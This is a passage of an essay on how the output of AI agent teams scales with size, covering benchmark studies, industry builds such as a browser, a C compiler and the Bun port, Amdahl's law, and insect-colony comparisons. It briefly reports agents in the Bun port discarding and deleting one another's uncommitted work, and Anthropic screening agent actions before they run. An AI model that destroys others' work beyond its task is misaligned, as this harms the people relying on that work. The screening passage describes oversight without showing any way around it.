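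For example, suppose a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, and its wrong answers on the hard half are usually the same. Its average accuracy is 0.5, the variance across questions is 0.4² = 0.16, and the correlation between copies is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A vote of 30 copies is almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so it scores about 50%, the same as a single copy. But at least one of the 30 is right about 98% of the time, so someone who can recognise a correct answer could use the extra copies to raise accuracy from 50% to about 98%.

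Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern, less extreme, in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. These are averages over the models:

| Test | One agent is right | At least one of 30 is right |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 18.0% | 28.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% |

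All 30 copies failed on nearly half of the GSM8K problems. If the copies had been independent, at least one would have solved practically every problem. Voting barely helped, and the result was within half a point, on average, of what the researchers' model predicted.

The value of a large team therefore depends on whether its answers can be checked. A program can often do this for software. On the math benchmark GSM8K, 30 agents score up to 20 percentage points higher than one agent if a program can test their answers, but the extra 29 add almost nothing if the team can only vote. Even with perfect checking, adding agents stops helping once the team has solved every question that the model has some chance of solving.

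Letting agents revise their answers helped much more than voting, but the number of teammates made almost no difference. On GSM8K, revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points in teams of two and by 26.6 points in teams of 30. The gain was large partly because the prompts made agents answer before reasoning, so they could not use their reasoning until the second round. A single agent with five times as many tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) gained 12.4 points.

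Averaging numerical estimates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but it can't reduce an error that all the estimates share. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, and found that the copies again shared their errors. If the copies' shared error on a question is b and the spread between copies is σ, the average of N copies has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/N. The shared part, b², made up about 87% of the total. Removing all of the other 13% would shrink the typical error by only about 7%, and they found a reduction of about 6%. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference value rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for 30.

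### Mixing different models

Copies of a model share mistakes because they share training, so an obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, this lowered c from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA and from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard. Because β stayed near zero, the ceiling rose from between 1.2 and 1.8 agents to between 1.8 and 2.9 but did not disappear, although they describe the result as an escape from the hard ceiling.

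Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, study variety directly. Their measure, K*, estimates how many distinct lines of reasoning a team's outputs contain, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It takes four steps:

1. A separate model converts each agent's output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
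2. The researchers compute the similarity of every pair of outputs (1 for the same meaning, 0 for unrelated ones) and arrange the results in an n × n table.
3. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how evenly the outputs spread over different directions.
4. They calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues, H = −Σλ log₂ λ, and K* = 2^H.

For two agents whose outputs have similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. K* is 1 when the outputs are identical and 2 when they are unrelated. With s = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is 1.22.

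Yang and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some teams consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions. In other teams, the agents differed in their assigned personas (such as "expert mathematician"), in the underlying model, or in both.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones by voting | Best accuracy at any size |
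|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Identical teams stopped improving at about four agents and varied ones at about eight. But the figures for identical teams are averages over the three models. A mixed team can beat that average without beating the best of the three, so someone who already knows which model is best may gain less from mixing than the table implies. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that on questions with one right answer, mixed teams did much better than their average member but no better than their strongest one. On Fermi problems, however, a mixed team of five small models beat all its members, probably because different models err in different directions.

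K* is also an imprecise guide to accuracy. On ARC science questions with voting, using different personas raised K* by 0.149 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* by only 0.044 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas seem to change how the agents write more than what they know. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning whether or not they bear on the answer, and that useful variety has to come from different routes to the correct answer.

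### Dividing a task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine, and Fortuna and Bertalanič apply his scheme to AI agents. On an additive task, such as searching a pile of documents, the group's output is the sum of what the members do. On a conjunctive task, every step has to succeed, so the group does only as well as its weakest member. If a job has seven steps and each agent completes its step 95% of the time, the job succeeds about 70% of the time.

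The largest controlled comparison of ways to divide work is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks that take many steps and require tools. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without checking them.
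- **Centralized:** one agent hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralized:** all the agents exchange messages over several rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** one agent coordinates, and the others can also message each other.

One Claude model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 configurations. The table shows the average score of a single agent and the scores of the best and worst kinds of team relative to it.

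| Task set | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 0.318 | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 0.344 | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
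| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The structure of the task explains much of the variation in results. A financial question divides naturally into parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. When Kim and colleagues gave this job to a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

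The results for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The typical margin of error for one configuration was about ±20 percentage points, much larger than most of the differences between teams on those two benchmarks.

The comparison also differs from adding workers to a colony. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a larger team had less reasoning to use, whereas a new worker adds to a colony's total labour. The study is therefore good evidence about whether to split a fixed amount of work, but much weaker evidence about what an operator gets by paying for more agents.

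### Is there a point where teams stop helping?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent plausibly leaves less for teammates to improve, but the evidence for this particular threshold is weak.

In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 0.45. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain, and the researchers stopped treating it as a confirmed effect when they accounted for correlations between results on the same task set. In that analysis,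 the single agent's score remained significant, but its coefficient was positive, which means only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well.

Some of the results also contradict the threshold. Single agents scored 0.629 on Workbench, and decentralized teams still scored higher. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models scored 0.465 alone and 0.79 in centralized teams, while Google's rose from 0.28 to 0.74. Google's models gained 164% and OpenAI's 70%, but the difference is smaller in percentage points (46 against 33). Whether the work can be divided seems to matter more than how good the single agent is.

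Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back from the fit. Those configurations came from the same six task sets as the data used to fit it, and the researchers acknowledge that the formula has trouble predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

### What coordination costs

Agents that talk to each other take many more turns to finish a task, with little difference in how often they succeed. These are Kim and colleagues' averages:

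| Arrangement | Turns per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 0.370 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 0.477 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 0.463 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 0.452 |

They also report that single agents achieved five times as many successes per thousand tokens as hybrid teams. Since the success rates are so similar, the equal budgets must have left out many of the tokens the teams used for messages.

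The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fit it with 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, which implies about 157 turns for a team of ten. In some ant colonies, by contrast, energy use rises more slowly than colony size. But the formula comes from teams of at most four agents, and it averages over teams organized in very different ways. Teams of three took 11 turns when they worked independently and 26 when they debated, so the steep rise depends on how much the agents talk.

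In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size, and centralized teams of that model gained less and less beyond five agents.

Unchecked teamwork may also let mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

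### Longer chains of specialists

Agents can also work one after another, as honey bees do when a forager hands nectar to a receiver. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) built chains of three, five and seven agents and compared them with a single agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. In the chain of three, one agent solves the task, a second tests the solution and can send it back, and a third writes a summary. The chain of five adds an agent that explores the system first and another that gives final approval. The chain of seven splits the solving between a planner and a solver, and adds an agent that refines the result.

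| Agents | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, GPT-5-nano | Tokens written by GPT-5-mini, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 |

GPT-5-mini did best with five agents, but almost all of the gain came from going from one agent to three. GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, showed no consistent gain at any team size. Sander and colleagues conclude that a team can amplify a capable model's abilities but can't make up for a weak model.

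Performance drops at seven agents mostly because of timeouts. Terminal-Bench stops an agent that takes too long, and work in a chain of seven passes through more agents before it is done. With GPT-5-mini, the average number of timeouts per run rose from about 3 with one agent to 50 with seven. A longer time limit might well move the peak.

The peak is also uncertain. When Sander and colleagues gave credit for each automated test passed, not just for whole tasks, the four set-ups scored between 0.514 and 0.543, and those scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.04 between runs. They also report that the chain of five solved 47 different tasks at least once, against 38 for the single agent. But the chain had five attempts at each task and the single agent had three, and the extra attempts alone would raise its count.

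Variation between runs was a problem at every size. With GPT-5-mini, fewer than half of the tasks that a system solved at least once were solved every time. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents tend to accept the earlier agents' understanding of the task. If the solver and the tester misread the instructions in the same way, the approver has little reason to object. The researchers recommend telling the checking agents to look for faults.

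### Identical agents in conversation

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams with almost no structure. One to eight agents running on the same model took turns in a conversation for three rounds. Each agent read everything said so far, and after the last round the first agent wrote the final answer. The questions were mostly multiple-choice.

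The amount the agents read rises roughly with the square of the team size, because each agent rereads the whole conversation before contributing. In three rounds, four agents make 12 contributions and read 66 earlier ones in total, while eight agents make 24 and read 276, more than four times as many.

With open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy only fell as agents were added. With models of 70 or 72 billion, it typically rose to a peak and then declined. Accuracy fell most in logic and mathematics, probably because a chain of reasoning breaks up when agents take turns. On abstract algebra, the larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Accuracy fell less on factual questions, since a wrong remark doesn't invalidate everything after it.

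To test whether conversation length caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded every conversation with neutral text to the same total length. The rise and fall remained. The pattern also appeared in a different kind of group chat, with somewhat higher peaks. They infer that coordination itself causes the decline.

Their evidence for an exact best size is weak. They asked 17 questions per subject three times each, for 51 answers. In the padded test, the abstract algebra scores were 61% with two agents (31 correct answers), 73% with four (37) and 65% with eight (33). A difference of four answers out of 51 could easily be luck. The researchers also excluded cases in which fewer than two team sizes matched the single agent, so the remaining cases are more likely to show a rise before the fall. The result for small models is better supported, because it appeared in both model families and agrees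 with what Sander and colleagues found for GPT-5-nano.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a single agent reasoning step by step also did far better than the best loosely structured team.

### Very large teams and long tasks

Most of these teams have fewer than ten members, and none has more than 30. An earlier exception is MacNet, a system introduced in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) to link more than a thousand agents in a network. Each agent passes its work only to its neighbours, so no agent has to read everything. As agents were added, the quality of the results followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelling off. Irregular networks did better than regular ones.

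MacNet shows that a collective can grow past a thousand agents without being overwhelmed by its own messages, provided that it limits what each agent reads. It suggests that most of the benefit comes well below that size. But the models it used are now more than two years old, and its curve for refining one piece of work doesn't show what a thousand agents could do with a thousand separate pieces.

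The age and size of the models limit the other experiments too. Bertalanič and Fortuna, and Yang and colleagues, worked mainly with open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their few tests of stronger models suggest that these benefit less from copies. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, c rose to 0.96 on MMLU-Hard, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.95 on the arithmetic problems. But these tests used fixed questions, where a strong model leaves little for other agents to add.

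For divided tasks, there is even less evidence on newer models. Sander and colleagues ran their five-agent chain with GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, and it solved 71.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, which put it in the middle of the public ranking among agents using the same model. They didn't test other chain lengths with this model, so the score doesn't show whether five agents were better than one.

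The tasks were also short. Kim and colleagues' single agents needed about seven turns on average, which fits easily in one agent's working memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a project that takes weeks, a single agent would lose track of what it had done. Splitting the work might then help even if coordination takes a lot of effort. Kim and colleagues list long tasks among the things they didn't test, and they leave open whether larger teams would begin to specialise, as larger insect colonies sometimes do, or would use their effort on messages.

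## Large groups of AI agents in use

Companies that develop AI agents have run larger groups of them than most researchers have, on projects lasting days or weeks. Their engineers describe in detail what went wrong as they added agents and how they fixed the problems. But they measured their own systems, on projects that mostly succeeded.

### Searching the web in parallel

Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents to search for different parts of it, and combines what they find. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent running the company's Claude Opus 4 model, with subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system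 found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

The team also used far more computing power. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses about 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If those averages applied to the test, the team scored 1.9 times as high as the single agent but only about half as much per token. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On a related web-search test, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, and the best kind of team scored only 9% higher.

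A single agent can't simply use 3.75 times as many tokens, though, because its working memory is limited. Each subagent reads its own sources and passes on only its findings, so the team can read far more than one agent could.

Early versions wasted much of this capacity. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. When one lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead agent give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries. They also added rules for team size to its instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

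The lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents before it continues, so each batch takes as long as its slowest subagent. Suppose search times follow an exponential distribution with an average of five minutes. With n subagents, the first finishes after 5/n minutes on average, the next after another 5/(n − 1), and so on, so the whole batch takes an average of 5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) minutes. Five subagents finish 25 minutes of searching in about 11 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2. Fifty finish 250 minutes of searching in about 22 minutes, a speed-up of 11. The larger batch does more searching per minute, but each subagent in it does only about half as much per minute.

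In June 2025, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams, because coding has fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel than research does. Within eight months, some of the largest groups that developers had described were writing software.

### Twenty agents and one shared file

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which all agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no two would take the same one. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

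Lin's team then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy.

The next designs separated planning from coding. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the final version:

1. A root planner breaks the goal into tasks and writes no code itself.
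2. If part of the project is large enough, the planner hands it to a subplanner, which can divide it again.
3. Each worker takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers.
4. The worker's report goes back to the planner that requested the task, which uses it to plan further work.

This design keeps communication manageable. If 100 agents can all message each other, there are 4,950 pairs, but a tree connecting them has only 99 links. Agents also don't have to read every message, as they would in a group chat.

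The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour (a commit is a saved set of changes) and writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents. But in an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once and made thousands of commits an hour. At 1,000 commits an hour, each agent would commit once every two hours if there were 2,000 agents, or once every 18 minutes if there were 300, so the published figures don't allow a reliable estimate of output per agent.

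Lin's account is more useful on what slowed the system down. The team removed an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to go through it and it became a bottleneck. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also caused delays, since one typo could stall the whole system as many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's work. The team instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

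Hundreds of agents compiling the code at once also overloaded the disk. In a later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained packages, spent much less time waiting for compilation and worked several times faster. So the project's structure affected how many agents could usefully work on it.

Lin claims "linear scaling of token throughput", but tokens measure the system's effort rather than its results. The team originally aimed to get ten times the meaningful output from ten times the computing power, and Lin publishes no comparison of group sizes that would show whether it succeeded. Lines of code are a poor measure of that output, since the first version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a complete one, which Lin attributes to the initial instructions.

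### Sixteen agents and one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller group with almost no management. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. These agents got in each other's way only when they wanted the same task, whereas Cursor's agents had all queued for one file. This is probably why locks worked here, although the slightly smaller group may also have helped.

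At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that handles the kernel correctly. Each agent compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that agent's selection, so different agents found different bugs.

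Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 files each trigger a different bug and each agent tests a random fortieth of the kernel. The expected number of different bugs that 16 agents find is 40 × (1 − (39/40)^16), or about 13. When only four bugs are left, at most four of the 16 agents can be working on different bugs, however Carlini divides the files. Adding agents helps less as fewer separate problems remain.

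The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a bootable version of Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the machine code it generates is slower than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of the process on x86 computers. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining problems but did not fully succeed. Carlini thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. More copies of the model would probably not have helped much.

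### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and monitored the agents for most of the 11 days.

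At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or fixed code, two reviewed it for faults, and one applied the corrections, so only a quarter of the agents were writing new code at any time. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

These agents also interfered with each other. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent ran a command that set aside uncommitted changes, another brought them back, and a third deleted them. Sumner banned such commands and split the work among four separate copies of the code. Later, one slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

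Sumner published an hour-by-hour record of the commits, which shows that the agents added about 796,000 lines on the first day of coding, counting any they later rewrote. None of that code worked yet. The agents spent the rest of the project getting it to compile and pass Bun's tests, so writing the first draft instantly would have ended the project only about a day sooner.

Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, but clearing the rest on Linux took another day and a half. As with the compiler, few problems were left to share out, and they were probably the hardest ones.

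The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all of which his team has fixed, and it fixed 128 older bugs. The agents could work this fast largely because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. A project without such a suite would need people to do much more of the checking.

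### No project with two group sizes

| Project | Agents at once | Reported result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Usually 3–5 subagents | Scored 90.2% above one agent | Minutes per question | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's browser | Several hundred to 2,000 | Over 1 million lines | About a week | Trillions of tokens |
| C compiler | 16 | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
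| Bun in Rust | About 64 | About 1 million lines | 11 days | About $165,000 |

In every row, the figures come from employees of a company that sells AI agents, and only the research system has a direct comparison with a single agent. Nobody repeated a project with a different number of agents, so these accounts don't show whether the sixteenth or the sixty-fourth agent added as much as the second. Repeating one this way would not necessarily cost much more than the original project. If four agents had built the compiler in the same 2,000 sessions, they would have used about the same number of tokens but taken eight weeks instead of two. Comparing the actual time and cost with those predictions would show what extra agents contribute.

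The developers also changed several things at once. Cursor's team changed models, instructions and structure during the project. Carlini had already tried the same task with earlier Claude models, and the compiler that Opus 4.5 wrote could not compile any large projects. At least part of the later compiler's success therefore came from a better model.

The accounts are also subject to selection bias. They describe failures along the way, but only in projects that their teams thought worth publishing, much as a nest census covers only the colonies that survived.

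Outsiders have checked some of the results. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new version of Bun is in everyday use. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed Carlini's project and was generally impressed. These checks confirm that the software exists and is reasonably good, but they don't show how much the number of agents mattered.

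### Thirty thousand agents in one company

According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and works with people on more than 90% of it. No part of the work is fully autonomous.

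Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. In one month it made more than a billion of these screening decisions and blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. Having people review each action for ten seconds would have taken about 17,000 of them working full time, so software must do nearly all of the screening.

The number of agents measures how much AI labour the company uses rather than its output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, comes closer to measuring output. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without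 it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains.

The same report includes a rare comparison of agents with people, on an AI safety problem with a measurable score. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. A group of agents that shared their findings closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The comparison also does not test whether large groups of agents do better than small ones.

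No one has independently checked these figures yet. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its employees get, which could eventually allow an independent check.

### How one slow step limits the total

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of the original time that nobody can speed up, and suppose agents do the rest k times as fast. The new time, as a share of the old, is s + (1 − s)/k, so the speed-up is

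1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two for human review and eight for writing code. If agents write the code eight times as fast, the project takes 2 + 1 = 3 weeks, which is about 3.3 times as fast. Even if they write it instantly, the review still takes two weeks, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

| Share that can't be sped up | Rest goes 2× as fast | 8× | 100× | Limit |
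|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If N agents do the divisible part N times as fast, the formula becomes N/(1 + (N − 1)s). This is the formula for effective team size from the previous section, with s in place of the correlation ρ. The speedup of a team with 20% fixed work therefore approaches the same limit, at the same rate, as the effective size of a team of voters whose answers have a correlation of 0.2.

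Cursor's first design gives a rough idea of how large the fixed share can be. If 20 agents achieve the throughput of two or three, solving the formula for s gives between 30% and 47%, which limits any number of agents to between 2.1 and 3.4 times the throughput of one. The agents were waiting for a lock rather than for a person, but the effect on total throughput is the same. Cursor's team had to remove the lock before adding agents could help.

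Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code, which it explains with Amdahl's law. The amount of code it merges has risen eightfold. If engineers used to spend 20% of their time reviewing code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take 160% of their time. They could keep up with the same care only if reviewing had taken no more than 12.5% of their time before. Otherwise, they must now read faster, read less of the code or rely on software to read it for them.

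Speeding up the slow step can be more effective than adding agents. In the ten-week project, once agents write code eight times as fast, halving the review time brings the total down to two weeks, the same as using an unlimited number of agents with review time unchanged. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. The tool is useful, but dropping human review entirely could be risky.

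Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but cheap agents let a company start projects it would otherwise not attempt. Sumner writes that his team would never have ported Bun by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A company's total output can therefore grow even if no single project speeds up much. But somebody still has to choose and check the extra projects, and Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

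## What the insect evidence can say about AI collectives

None of the companies that run large groups of agents has published the same project done with two group sizes, so it is tempting to borrow an answer from insects. The argument would run like this:

1. Output per worker falls as a colony grows.
2. Groups of AI agents resemble colonies in whatever causes the fall.
3. So the gains from adding agents level off.
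4. So there is little pressure for AI development to end in one large system.

This argument fails in several places. Some failures suggest agents would do better than it implies, and others suggest they would do worse.

### The claim about output per worker

Large colonies are the most like a group of thousands of agents, and the claim that output per worker falls as colonies grow has the least support there, with a pooled slope of about 0.99. The decline looks real mainly in small groups of paper wasps, whose members compete over who lays the eggs, and perhaps in some sweat bees.

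Even if output per worker does decline as colonies grow, total output can keep rising. With an exponent of 0.89, the bottom of the interval for large-colony insects, doubling a colony still multiplies its output by 1.85. With an exponent near 0.5, like that of the paper wasps in southern Spain, doubling the group multiplies output by about 1.41. The argument that gains level off depends on colonies in which one more worker adds almost nothing, and the only field evidence of that is weak and comes from the same wasps, in groups of about ten.

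### Sorting the causes

Jeanne and colleagues note that Michener suspected workers in larger groups get in each other's way or work at cross purposes. AI agents certainly get in each other's way too, but that general likeness isn't enough to draw conclusions about AI collectives, because each cause of falling output follows a different mathematical relationship.

| Cause in colonies | Counterpart among AI agents |
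|---|---|
| Waiting at handovers | Waiting for a lock, a reviewer or the slowest subagent |
| Longer search trips | Several agents searching the same sources |
| Workers held in reserve | Agents or chips kept free |
| One queen's limit on eggs | No clear one |
| Crowding in the nest | No clear one |
| Competition to breed | Depends on what the agents are trying to do |
| No close counterpart | Copies that make the same mistakes |

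The insect findings on waiting apply best to AI agents. In a hive, random mismatches between foragers and receivers shrink as the colony grows, so bees wait less. The same should happen among agents if any free agent can take over from any other. But a step that agents must take one at a time limits the whole group's output, however large the group is.

When agents hand over work, they lose information as well as time. A bee that passes nectar to a receiver may have to wait, but most of the nectar arrives. An agent passes on only a summary. Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax", meaning that agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. As a rough calculation, if each coordinator directs ten agents and each level of the hierarchy passes on 90% of what matters, a group of 1,000 agents would need three levels of coordinators, and about 73% would reach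 the top.

| Agents at the bottom | Levels | Share that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 53% |

If a hierarchy of agents adds one level with each tenfold increase in size, and each level passes on 90% of what it receives, then output per agent falls by 10% with each tenfold increase, assuming an agent's output is proportional to what reaches it. Total output then scales with size to the power 1 + log₁₀ 0.9, or about 0.95. If each level passed on only half, the exponent would be about 0.70. Both losses matter, but neither puts a ceiling on total output, because the number of levels grows much more slowly than the number of agents.

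The evidence on foraging applies only partly to AI agents that search. As a colony grows, its foragers have to make longer trips, but the thousandth agent can reach a web page as easily as the first. Like ants, though, agents use up what there is to find, and after that more searchers add little.

Whether a reserve lowers output per worker depends on what is counted. A resting ant still counts as a worker and still burns food, so a large reserve lowers a colony's output per worker. An AI agent that isn't running uses no computing power, and an operator would probably not count it. The chips it would have run on cost money even when idle, but the operator can lend them to another project.

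Egg-laying limits and crowded nests may explain some of the declines in output per worker that biologists have measured, such as those in laboratory fire ants, but these limits don't carry over to AI agents. An operator whose planning agent can't produce tasks fast enough can add another planner, as Cursor's engineers did, and one whose agents overload a disk can add more disks. These bottlenecks come from a particular set-up and don't limit groups of agents in general.

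The last row of the table, by contrast, gives a reason why output could level off sooner in groups of agents than in colonies on some kinds of work. Workers in a colony differ in age, size and experience, and even full sisters differ genetically. Copies of one model start out identical and share mistakes. Nest censuses contain nothing comparable, so they can't show the effect of those mistakes.

### Agents with the same aims

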